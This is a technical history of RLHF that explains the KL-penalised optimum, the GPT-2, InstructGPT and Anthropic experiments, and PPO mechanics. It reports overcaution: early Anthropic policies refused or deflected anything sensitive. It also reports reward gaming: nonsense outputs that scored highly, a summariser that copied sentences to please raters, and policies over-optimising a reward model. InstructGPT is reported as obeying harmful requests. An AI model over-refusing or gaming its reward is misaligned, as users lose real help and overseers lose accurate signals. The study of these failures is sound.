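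Ziegler and colleagues stated the optimum in one line without deriving it. Korbak and colleagues gave the proof through the divergence from $\pi^*$ and concluded that RLHF with the penalty matches the policy to a target distribution. They noted that the possible targets are limited. For example, a reward for individual responses cannot express the requirement that half of all generated texts mention women, because no single text can satisfy or violate it.

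In Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, the optimum goes by the name "reward-tilted reference": one takes the reference model, multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescales. The formula does not hand developers a finished policy, though, because $Z$ is a sum over every possible response. The story continuations of Ziegler and colleagues were 24 tokens long, with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there were more than $10^{112}$ of them per prompt. (DPO, a later method, uses the formula in a way that makes $Z$ cancel.)

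The ratio between two responses does not involve $Z$ at all:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \times e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$$

The constant that comparisons leave undetermined cancels out here, but the scale of the scores does not. Doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so a value of $\beta$ means little without knowing the scale of the rewards. With an unscaled Bradley–Terry reward, if raters prefer A to B by odds of 3 to 1, then $r_A - r_B$ is ln 3. At $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of A against B by 3. At $\beta = 0.1$, it multiplies them by $3^{10}$, or about 59,000, which turns a fairly mild preference among the raters into a near-certainty in the policy.

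### A worked example

Suppose the reference model gives responses A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2, so the least likely response has the highest score. With $\beta = 1$, the tilted weights are $0.5 \times e^0 = 0.5$, $0.3 \times e^1 = 0.815$ and $0.2 \times e^2 = 1.478$. They add up to $Z = 2.793$. Dividing each by $Z$ gives the optimal policy, (0.18, 0.29, 0.53). Repeating the calculation for other values of $\beta$ gives:

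| $\beta$ | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.76 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 1.76 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 0.000000005 | 0.00007 | 0.9999 | 2.00 | 1.61 |

At $\beta = 10$ the policy barely moves from the reference, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it gives C almost every time. Its KL divergence from the reference is then 1.61 nats, close to ln 5, the value for a policy that always gives a response with a reference probability of one in five.

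The example also confirms the identity. At $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy has an objective of 1.35 − 0.32 = 1.03, which is ln $Z$. A policy that always gives C has a reward of 2 and a penalty of 1.61, so its objective is 0.39. The unchanged reference model has a reward of 0.70 and no penalty, so at this $\beta$, always giving the best response is worse than not training at all. These two policies fall short of the optimum by 0.64 and 0.33, which are also their KL divergences from $\pi^*$.

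### The penalty as Bayesian inference

The formula for the optimum has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence and rescales. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that RLHF should be understood this way. The reference model is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the strength of the evidence, and the optimal policy is the posterior. Policy optimisation then amounts to variational inference, which searches the distributions a network can represent for one close to a posterior that is too hard to compute.

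The correspondence is literal when $\beta = 1$ and the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. Then $e^r$ is that probability, and $\pi^*$ is what the reference model would write given that the text is inoffensive. If the reference model gives only two replies, equally often, and they have a 90% and a 10% chance of being inoffensive, the optimal policy gives them 90% and 10% of the time. Treating $e^r$ as a probability requires that the reward never be positive, because a probability cannot exceed 1. Any reward with an upper limit can be made to meet this condition by subtracting a constant, which does not change the optimal policy.

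For other rewards, the policy is easier to picture as the result of filtering. In the worked example, filtering draws responses from the reference model and keeps each with probability $e^{(r - 2)/\beta}$, where 2 is the highest score. At $\beta = 1$ it keeps every C, 37 per cent of the Bs and 14 per cent of the As. Among the surviving responses, A, B and C have exactly the probabilities 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. Filtering needs no further training but discards most of what the model writes, whereas RLHF trains the model once to produce roughly the filtered distribution directly. Korbak and colleagues count both as methods of inference, with filtering working by sampling and RLHF by approximation.

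Their main argument for this view is that, without a penalty, the optimal policy would always give the single top-scoring response, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training tried every possible text. Bad rewards and poor exploration make this collapse worse, but they do not cause it. Someone who asks for a story probably does not want the same story as everyone else, even if it is the best one.

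One objection is that some tasks, such as translation, need only one good answer per prompt. Korbak and colleagues reply that a full distribution can also show how uncertain the model is, and that the most likely translation is often poor. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the harm depend on the task, and the objective includes no such dependence.

They also argue that reinforcement learning deserves little of the credit for RLHF. They credit the divergence instead, because maximising reward without a KL term degrades the model, while other methods that minimise a divergence from a target distribution work well without being reinforcement learning. This is a claim about which description is more illuminating. Both are mathematically valid, since maximising KL-penalised reward and minimising the divergence have the same optimum.

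How much protection against collapse does the penalty give? *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) offers a proof that a policy with the penalty cannot collapse, because the optimum gives some probability to every response that the reference model can produce. The proof is correct, but the probability can be as small as the 0.000000005 in the last row of the table. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a bound in the other direction. If the best response has a reference probability of $p$ and beats all the others by at least $\Delta$, the optimal policy gives it a probability of at least

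$$\frac{p}{p + (1 - p)\, e^{-\Delta/\beta}}$$

If the reference model gives a response one time in a million, a reward lead of about 18 times $\beta$ raises its probability under the optimal policy above 99 per cent. At $\beta = 0.1$, that is a lead of only 1.84. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pull towards a single output to the expected-reward objective itself. The KL term only opposes this pull, so developers have to tune it. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian view offers limited guidance on choosing settings such as $\beta$.

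The Bayesian reading also does not establish that the reward is right. Suppose the score of 2 for response C is a mistake and the correct score is −1. At $\beta = 1$ the optimal policy should then give C about 5 per cent of the time, but with the mistaken score it gives C 53 per cent of the time, and the inference is valid in both cases. Korbak and colleagues say in their discussion of limitations that they take the reward model as given, and they describe it as a proxy that a policy can exploit. They do distinguish two ways of failing, which are specifying the wrong target distribution and approximating the right one badly. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), extends the view to other ways of conditioning a language model on evidence about human preferences, including during pretraining.

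### Training GPT-2 on human choices

Ziegler and colleagues used the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. In the style tasks, the model continued an excerpt from a novel for 24 tokens. Raters then chose the continuation that was most "positive and happy" or most "vividly descriptive". The reference model for these tasks was GPT-2 further trained on books. In the other tasks, GPT-2 summarised news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, or posts from Reddit.

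Raters working for the company Scale AI chose the best of four outputs at a time, because reading the prompt takes effort and four options make better use of it than two. The reward model extended the Bradley–Terry formula accordingly, so that the probability of choosing option $b$ is

$$P(b) = \frac{e^{r(x, y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{r(x, y_i)}}$$

With only two options, this is the logistic function of the difference in scores. The labels were noisy. Pairs of raters chose the same option 38 per cent of the time for positive continuations and 46 per cent of the time for Reddit summaries, compared with 25 per cent by chance. Even the researchers agreed with each other only about 60 per cent of the time. An earlier version of the task asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but the ratings drifted as raters got used to the improving outputs.

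The researchers rescaled the reward model's scores on the reference model's outputs to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then trained the policy with PPO on two million sampled outputs. A practical problem was that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds could end at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For the style tasks they therefore picked a target divergence and adjusted $\beta$ during training to reach it:

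$$e_t = \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{\text{KL}_t - \text{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\, e_t)$$

The clip function keeps the relative error $e_t$ between −0.2 and 0.2. Suppose the target is 6 nats and the policy is at 6.6. The relative error is 0.1, so $\beta$ rises by 1 per cent, which pulls the policy back slightly more strongly. If the policy is at 9 nats, the error of 0.5 is clipped to 0.2 and $\beta$ rises by 2 per cent. No single step can change $\beta$ by more than that, but 35 such steps would double it. If the policy stays too close to the reference model, $\beta$ shrinks in the same way. Lambert traces this adjustment to an early variant of PPO that doubled or halved its coefficient to keep the KL divergence near a target, and says that developers later went back to a small fixed $\beta$ or dropped the KL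 penalty.

The targets were 6 nats for descriptive continuations and 10 for positive ones. Ten nats over 24 tokens is about 0.42 per token, so the tokens the policy chose were typically about 1.5 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model. Over a whole continuation, this compounds to a factor of about 22,000.

### What happened without the penalty

To study the method under controlled conditions, the researchers replaced the raters with a classifier trained on Amazon reviews to estimate how positive a text was. The classifier's log-odds served as the true reward. A policy trained on a reward model learned from 20,000 to 60,000 simulated choices did nearly as well as one trained on the classifier directly.

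They also trained a policy on this reward with no penalty. Whatever the excerpt was about, the policy continued it with "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier gave this an average score of about +8, which corresponds to a 99.97 per cent chance that the text is positive. The argument about collapse predicts the identical outputs, but the high score for nonsense is a separate failure, caused by the classifier's mistake. When the researchers replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, the outputs varied more but were still nonsense, with phrases such as "Love this ride instantly" appearing repeatedly. To avoid nonsense, the policy also needed the part of the penalty that favours text likely under the reference model.

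The researchers knew the true reward, so they could compare the trained policies with the optimal one. They sampled many continuations from the reference model and weighted each by $e^{r/\beta}$ to estimate the optimal policy's reward without training anything. After training on two million samples, a small GPT-2 was still well short of the best reward possible at its KL divergence, though longer training closed most of the gap. At larger divergences the comparison would have needed too many samples, because the continuations that carry most of the weight are too rare in the reference model's output.

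For summaries, the researchers fixed $\beta$ at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. Rewards were scaled to a variance of 1, so at $\beta = 0.1$ the closed-form solution multiplies the odds of one output over another by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, when its reward is one standard deviation higher. The true optimum at these settings would be very close to collapse. If the trained policies stayed varied, that was probably partly because training stopped long before it reached the optimum, and not only because of the penalty.

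### Style and summaries

For style, 5,000 choices were enough to train GPT-2 to write continuations that raters preferred to the reference model's 88 per cent of the time for positivity and 86 per cent for descriptiveness. In one excerpt, three people walk up to the counter of a police station. One of the reference model's continuations has someone ask "Hello, can I help you?", while one of the tuned model's has the constable smile and wave them in, his eyes twinkling. Raters also preferred the tuned model to the one trained on the Amazon classifier 77 per cent of the time. Using 20,000 choices instead of 5,000 made no clear difference.

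The summarisation model, trained on 60,000 choices, did even better with raters, who preferred its summaries to ones written by people 96 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 84 per cent for news. The researchers called this result worrisome and found that the model was mostly copying, reproducing whole sentences from the source 71 per cent of the time on Reddit and 98 per cent on news. A trivial program that copies the first three sentences did slightly better than the trained model, with raters preferring its summaries for 55 per cent of Reddit posts and 60 per cent of news articles.

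Ziegler and colleagues described their models as "smart copiers" because they varied what they copied. The Reddit model began its summary with the first three words of the post 28 per cent of the time, but almost never did so if the post opened with a greeting such as "hi" or "okay, so". However, GPT-2 already skipped greetings before any training on human choices, so the reward model may not have contributed to this behaviour.

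Copying helps accuracy, because a sentence lifted from an article usually stays true. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each model for each source. On news, 29 of the copying model's summaries were accurate, compared with 19 from a model trained to imitate human-written summaries. On Reddit, the numbers were 26 and 8. A model trained first by imitation and then by RLHF copied far less, but only 20 of its news summaries and 11 of its Reddit summaries were accurate. It often swapped names or merged sentences that did not belong together. The researchers had told raters to penalise inaccuracy and had not mentioned copying, so the policy's behaviour was to some extent what they had asked for.

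That doesn't explain why raters preferred copied sentences to summaries that people had written. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that checking for copying is quick, so raters could work faster by relying mostly on that check. Some of the human-written summaries were also bad. One for a Reddit post about a musician reads, in full, "Emma music gud yes very love magic". Poor reference summaries are a less convincing explanation for the news articles, though. The evaluation could not show why raters preferred copying, because it used raters from the same company with the same instructions as the training. The researchers warned that such a test shows only that the model fits the raters' judgements, which may differ from what anyone wanted from a summary. The KL penalty didn't prevent the copying either, presumably because a sentence from the article is fluent, relevant text to which a language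 model already assigns a fairly high probability.

### Online labels and a reversed sign

The researchers also compared offline and online data collection. With offline data, raters judged only outputs of the starting model, before any reinforcement learning. With online data, they kept judging the current policy's outputs, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times. The choice made no difference on the style tasks. For summaries, raters preferred the online model's output in 64 per cent of Reddit posts and 65 per cent of news articles, although the paper's introduction gives the Reddit figure as 71 per cent. This agrees with the Pong result of Christiano and colleagues, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the differences between individual runs could be about as large as the benefit of online data. On Reddit, a model trained on 60,000 online labels lost to one trained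 on 30,000 in 60 per cent of posts.

Online collection was also hard to manage. Three processes had to run at the same time, and a bug in any of them stopped everything. By the time Scale AI identified a careless rater, some of that person's labels had already been used to train the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting labels in batches instead, starting each new batch only after the previous round of training has finished.

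One bug came from a code change that reversed the sign of the reward, so that training favoured the continuations raters would like least. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so training still pulled the policy towards natural language. In terms of the closed form, the target had become $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{-r/\beta}$, which favours fluent text with the lowest scores. The instructions had told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the policy soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the excerpt. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished. They suggested letting raters halt training if they saw something badly wrong, just as any worker in a Toyota factory can pull a cord to stop the production line.

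## 2020 to 2022: the full method applied to language assistants

Ziegler and colleagues trained a summariser that mostly copied sentences from the source text, and their raters liked its summaries more than the researchers did. Several of the researchers joined OpenAI's next summarisation project, which kept the method but changed how people supplied the comparisons. Within two years, OpenAI and Anthropic were applying RLHF to assistants that respond to almost any request in text.

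### Summaries of Reddit posts

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used Reddit posts that included a short summary by the poster. About two thirds of the posts concerned relationships. The researchers defined a good summary as one they would judge good, and hired raters because they could not make enough comparisons on their own. They found raters through the freelancing site Upwork and the labelling companies Scale and Lionbridge. During paid training, raters sometimes saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the raters who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. They answered the raters' questions in a shared chat room and later dismissed the weakest raters.

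The instructions listed six qualities, roughly in order of importance: capturing the essence of the post, clarity, accuracy, serving the same purpose as the post, concision and matching the post's style. Before reading the post, raters wrote down what they thought each summary meant, which exposed ambiguities that someone who already knew the story would overlook. They then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how sure they were. The final dataset contained 64,832 comparisons, which the researchers collected in large batches, as Ziegler and colleagues had recommended.

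The main models had 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. Raters preferred the smaller model's summaries to the post authors' own 61 per cent of the time. For a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate the authors' summaries, the figure was 43 per cent. The 6.7-billion-parameter model did better than both, partly because its summaries were longer. After Stiennon and colleagues adjusted for length, raters preferred its summaries about 65 per cent of the time, about five percentage points less than before. It also summarised news articles almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries, although it had been trained only on Reddit posts.

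These results do not establish that comparisons teach a model more than demonstrations do. The raters spent thousands of hours on comparisons, while the imitating models learned from whatever Reddit users had written. Spending those hours writing good summaries might have closed some of the gap, but the researchers could not afford to test this. They also found that summaries eventually got worse if they trained the policy too hard against the reward model, an effect that later experiments measured in detail.

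### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues moved from one task to the many tasks that OpenAI's customers typed into the Playground, a web page for trying out its models. Almost half of these prompts asked the model to write something, such as a story or an advertisement. Others asked for ideas, answers, rewrites or conversation. Over 96 per cent of all the prompts were in English.

About 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI, wrote the demonstrations and ranked the responses. They had passed a screening test that measured how closely they agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and which responses were better. Candidates also wrote responses to sensitive prompts and named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise offensive speech.

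The researchers asked the contractors to work out what the user wanted and, for the training data, to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, they reversed this order on most tasks. They said they cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness, but that training for them would have raised hard questions about when the model should refuse. The reward model therefore learned different priorities from those used in the final evaluation. InstructGPT usually obeyed harmful requests, and when prompted to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic output than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

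The InstructGPT policies had 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. In the best-known result, raters preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85 per cent of comparisons, and in 71 per cent when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions.

One pair of outputs helps explain the result. Given a French prompt for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, the largest InstructGPT started telling the story, while GPT-3 wrote three more story prompts, as a web page listing writing exercises might. The smaller model could often win such comparisons by doing what the user asked, without having more knowledge than GPT-3. Using prompts from InstructGPT users may also have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so the researchers repeated the evaluation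 on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3 and got similar results.

Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model, including the remedy for lost abilities described below, used 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. (One petaflop/s-day is the computing done in a day by a machine that performs $10^{15}$ calculations per second.) On tasks where the answer should come only from the supplied text, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. InstructGPT showed no clear improvement on two tests of social bias.

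### From a ranking to pairs

To collect comparisons faster, Ouyang and colleagues gave raters between four and nine responses to rank at a time. If a rater ranks four responses A, B, C, D from best to worst, the ranking contains six pairs: A beats B, C and D, B beats C and D, and C beats D. In general, $K$ responses give

$$\binom{K}{2} = \frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

pairs, which is 36 when $K$ is 9. The researchers discarded ties. They had about 33,000 prompts with rankings and put the number of pairs at an order of magnitude more, which means hundreds of thousands.

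The loss for one prompt is the Bradley–Terry loss averaged over its pairs:

$$\ell(\phi) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{(y_w,\, y_l)} \log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)$$

Suppose four responses are ranked A, B, C, D from best to worst, and the reward model starts by giving them all the same score. Each pair pushes the winner's score up and the loser's score down by the same amount. A wins all three of its pairs, so its net push is three units up. B wins two and loses one, for a net of one unit up. C gets one unit down and D gets three. Dividing the loss by the number of pairs gives every prompt the same weight, so a prompt with nine responses does not count six times as much as one with four.

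At first the researchers shuffled the pairs from all the prompts together, and the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data. Each of a prompt's nine responses belonged to eight pairs, so the model trained on the same text in up to eight separate updates and started to memorise it. The researchers fixed this by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same batch, so that they contributed to a single update. This also reduced computation, because the model processed each of the nine responses once instead of processing two responses for each of the 36 pairs.

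The pairs taken from a ranking provide less evidence than the same number of independent comparisons. A rater who ranks A above B and B above C must also rank A above C, so the pair A and C adds little. For the same reason, rankings cannot show whether an individual rater's preferences are ever circular, which would violate the Bradley–Terry model.

### One step of PPO on a language model

The plain policy gradient reinforces every token in a high-scoring response equally, and it needs fresh responses after every update. PPO, an algorithm from 2017, estimates how much each token contributed and reuses each batch of responses for several small updates.

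The software draws a batch of prompts (512 for InstructGPT), and the policy generates a response to each. The software records the probability the policy gave each token. The reward model then gives each complete response one score, $r(x, y)$.

Next comes the KL penalty. The probability of a response is a product over its tokens, so the logarithm in the penalty is a sum over tokens, and the software can charge each token for its own part. The reward for token $t$ is

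$$r_t = -\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} \;+\; \begin{cases} r(x, y) & \text{if } t \text{ is the last token} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The rewards add up to the modified reward of Ziegler and colleagues, but the algorithm can now attribute drift from the reference model to the tokens that caused it.

The reward model's score still arrives only at the end. To spread it over the response, PPO uses a value model, a network that predicts from the text so far how much reward is still to come. Write $V_t$ for its prediction just before token $t$, with zero after the last token. If the prediction rises after a token, the token probably helped. The surprise at token $t$ is

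$$\delta_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t$$

The advantage $A_t$, the algorithm's estimate of how much better the token was than expected, adds a share of the later surprises:

$$A_t = \delta_t + \lambda A_{t+1}$$

Stiennon and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.95. Suppose the prompt is again "What is the capital of France?", and the policy answers "Probably Paris". The reward model gives this answer a score of 1, and $\beta$ is 0.1, larger than in practice to make the penalties visible.

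| | "Probably" | "Paris" | End marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the policy | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Probability under the reference model | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Reward $r_t$ | −0.041 | 0 | 1.022 |
| Value prediction $V_t$ | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Surprise $\delta_t$ | −0.141 | 0.400 | 0.122 |
| Advantage $A_t$ | 0.350 | 0.516 | 0.122 |

"Probably" receives a penalty of 0.041 because the policy has become more likely than the reference model to start this way. The value model also lowers its prediction after this word, then raises it sharply after "Paris". "Probably" still has a positive advantage because the response turned out better than predicted. With $\lambda$ at 0, the advantage would be −0.141 and would depend entirely on the value model's assessment of that one word. With $\lambda$ at 1, it would be 0.382, the difference between the whole response's reward and the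 first prediction. Developers set $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 because the value model may be wrong and the outcome of a single response is noisy.

The last part is the update. Let $\rho_t$ be the token's probability under the policy as it is now, divided by its probability when the policy wrote the response. For each token, PPO increases

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1 - \epsilon,\, 1 + \epsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

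where the clip function limits $\rho_t$ to the range from $1 - \epsilon$ to $1 + \epsilon$. For InstructGPT, $\epsilon$ was 0.2. The policy gave "Paris" a probability of 0.5, and the advantage is positive, so the update raises it. Above 0.6, the expression stops growing and the algorithm has no reason to push further. For a token with a negative advantage, the push would stop at 0.4. The minimum matters when an update has moved a token in the wrong direction. If the probability of "Paris" has dropped to 0.3, the unclipped term is the smaller one, so the push back up remains.

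At the first update, every $\rho_t$ is 1 and the gradient is the ordinary policy gradient with advantages in place of rewards. Clipping begins to matter after that, because Ouyang and colleagues split each batch into eight parts and updated the policy after each one. Stiennon and colleagues also went through every batch four times. Clipping limits how far the policy moves from the version that generated the current batch, while the KL penalty measures drift from the reference model over all of training. A policy could stay within the clipping range at every step and still drift far from the reference model. Each update also trains the value model to predict the rewards more accurately.

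The procedure therefore keeps four networks in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. The last stage of training changes only the policy and the value model. Ziegler and colleagues had used one network for both, but Stiennon and colleagues separated them, because early updates to the value predictions could damage the pretrained policy. They started the value model as a copy of the reward model. For the largest InstructGPT, the policy and the reference model had 175 billion parameters each, and the other two had 6 billion each, for a total of 362 billion. The researchers had found training unstable with a reward model of 175 billion parameters, and a value model of that size would have needed far more computing. (GRPO, a later algorithm, does without the value model.)

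### Lost abilities and the pretraining mix

RLHF made InstructGPT worse at some tasks outside its training. Ouyang and colleagues call this an alignment tax and worry that a high tax would give developers a reason to use models without RLHF. The table gives their results for 175-billion-parameter models given no worked examples in the prompt. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Higher scores are better.

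| Task | GPT-3 | SFT only | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

The last column shows the researchers' remedy. While training the policy with PPO, they also trained it to predict ordinary text from GPT-3's pretraining data. The objective becomes

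$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\!\left[r(x, y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\ln \pi(z)\big]$$

where $z$ is a passage of pretraining text and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the added term. At each update, the software computes one gradient from the policy's responses and another from the pretraining text, multiplies the second by $\gamma$, and adds the two. The researchers used eight times as many pretraining passages as responses and set $\gamma$ to 27.8. Raters liked the resulting models about as much as those trained without the mix, and the name InstructGPT normally refers to models trained with it.

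The remedy worked well on HellaSwag and fairly well on SQuADv2 and translation, but barely helped on DROP. The DROP score recovered much further when the prompt included worked examples, reaching 33.3 compared with GPT-3's 35.3. The table also suggests that reinforcement learning did not cause all of the damage, since most of the decline on DROP was already present in the model with only supervised fine-tuning. This comparison is rough, because the RLHF models started from a different supervised model, which had been trained for less time on the demonstrations.

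The researchers also tried a stronger KL penalty on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, measuring drift from the original GPT-3 and raising $\beta$ to 100 times its usual value of 0.02. Reading comprehension still did not recover fully, and the reward fell sharply. A likely reason is that the penalty only measures drift on responses to customers' prompts. A policy can stay close to the reference model on those prompts and still change how it answers questions about a passage. Pretraining text covers a much wider range of material than the prompts do.

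### Anthropic's assistant

A month after the InstructGPT paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) described a similar assistant built at Anthropic. The researchers gave their raters much more freedom. Most of the data came from US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and the rest from Upwork. The researchers selected workers by how well they wrote and how interesting their conversations were. They checked only afterwards how often the workers' choices agreed with their own, and found the agreement poor.

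Each worker held a conversation with the assistant, which offered two responses at every turn and continued from the one the worker chose. In one version of the task, the worker asked for help with anything that could be done in text and picked the more helpful and honest response. The researchers told workers that "lying isn't helpful" but otherwise left them to decide what helpful meant. In the other version, called red-teaming, the worker tried to provoke the assistant into harmful behaviour, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful response. The full dataset had about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 from red-teaming.

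Bai and colleagues trained seven models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They started from models trained to behave as if every input began with examples of good conversations, and did not use supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations. Their KL coefficient was 0.001. Since the divergence usually stayed below 100 nats, the penalty was usually less than 0.1, and they suspected that they could have left it out. They also found a simple relation between reward and KL divergence, which matters for the study of over-optimisation.

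In the main evaluation, workers preferred the assistant's responses to those of hired professional writers about 57 per cent of the time. The researchers cautioned that the test was not designed to expose the model's failures and might not reflect its performance on real tasks.

They also provided the best evidence up to then for collecting labels online. For about five weeks, they trained a new reward model and policy roughly every week and had the workers talk to the new policy. To rule out the effect of more data, they then trained two assistants for helpfulness on datasets of the same size, about 44,000 comparisons each. One dataset came entirely from the starting model, while two thirds of the other came from improved models. Workers clearly preferred the assistant trained on the second dataset. This result, obtained with human raters and a far larger model, supports the conclusion Christiano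 and colleagues drew from Pong, though the experiment compared only one run of each kind.

Unlike OpenAI's researchers, Bai and colleagues found almost no alignment tax in large models. Their small models got worse at standard tests after RLHF, but their models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when given no worked examples and did as well as before when given some. The choice of tests explains some of the difference, since Anthropic's set did not include DROP, SQuADv2 or translation. It doesn't explain all of it, because Anthropic's large models improved on HellaSwag, where InstructGPT without the pretraining mix got worse. Anthropic also didn't train its models on demonstrations, which might be another reason. Some of the tax may also reflect the format of the tests, as Bai and colleagues note that every permitted answer to a rigid question can be unnatural for a policy trained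 with RLHF.

### Helpfulness against harmlessness

Bai and colleagues trained some reward models mainly on helpfulness and others mainly on harmlessness. Each kind did much worse than chance at predicting preferences about the other quality. When someone asks how to rob a bank, the more helpful response is usually the more harmful one, so a model that has learned to reward only helpfulness will reliably pick the wrong response. Reward models trained on both kinds of data could learn when each applied, and larger models did this better. Policies trained on both were far harder to provoke into harmful responses than those trained on helpfulness alone, a result that Anthropic researchers repeated in *Constitutional AI* (2022).

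The policies had trouble being both helpful and harmless. Early versions gave the same exaggerated response to anything slightly sensitive, and advised users to seek therapy whenever they expressed any displeasure. The researchers found that these policies scored near the top of the range for harmlessness but could still improve a lot on helpfulness. Refusing is much easier to learn than being useful across thousands of different requests, because the model only has to recognise a dangerous request and decline it.

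The way they had collected the data made this worse. Red-teaming workers picked the more harmful response at each turn, so the conversations became steadily more harmful. Training treated the response they passed over as the preferred one, though it was often just the less bad of two bad responses. The reward model's training data therefore rarely included a good reply to someone who had spent several turns pursuing something dangerous. Such a reply might explain why the request was harmful and try to talk the person out of it, which the researchers compared to the work of a "hostage negotiator". Without examples of this, a flat refusal was about the best response the policy could learn.

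The researchers partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. They recommended that other developers have workers pick the better response in red-teaming as well, but workers who tried this found it confusing to provoke harmful responses and then pick the least harmful one.

### Whose preferences the models learned

The three projects show that RLHF can move a model towards the preferences of a particular group of people, for both summaries and open-ended requests. None of them tried to sample the preferences of a wider population, and each had a different target. Stiennon and colleagues trained raters to reproduce the researchers' own judgement, Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to guess what a customer wanted, and Bai and colleagues relied on crowdworkers' intuitions.

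Raters who had produced none of InstructGPT's training data preferred it to GPT-3 by about the same margin as those who had. In another test, the researchers divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on data from four of them and used the models to predict the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6 per cent, compared with 72.4 per cent for raters in the training groups. However, the raters who had produced no training data came from the same two companies as the original raters. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, most came from South-East Asia, Bangladesh or the United States, and about three quarters were under 35.

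The prompts also came from OpenAI's customers, whom it chose for most of the project from a waiting list that had started with its own employees. This tilted the group towards people in the employees' networks. The contractors could not see where a response would appear or who would read it. Businesses and their users might also want different things, for example if a business wants a chatbot that keeps people talking for as long as possible.

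Raters' choices in a comparison do not always reflect even their own values. Anthropic's workers presumably did not value false information, and the researchers had told them to reward honesty, but they often preferred responses containing broken web links, which they could have checked by clicking. The workers also judged helpfulness and harmlessness in separate tasks, so none of them decided how much of one to give up for the other. The researchers influenced that balance by changing the share of helpfulness prompts in training.

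Ouyang and colleagues thought it impossible to train one system that matches everyone's preferences at once, or that makes compromises everyone would endorse. They suggested models that different groups could adapt to their own values, but noted that these models might still affect people outside the group. Stiennon and colleagues had thought it fairly straightforward to decide what makes a good summary. But they wrote that researchers' labels are probably not the right standard for tasks where people disagree about what a model should do, and that developers should hire raters from the groups the model will affect.

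## From 2022: measuring reward over-optimisation

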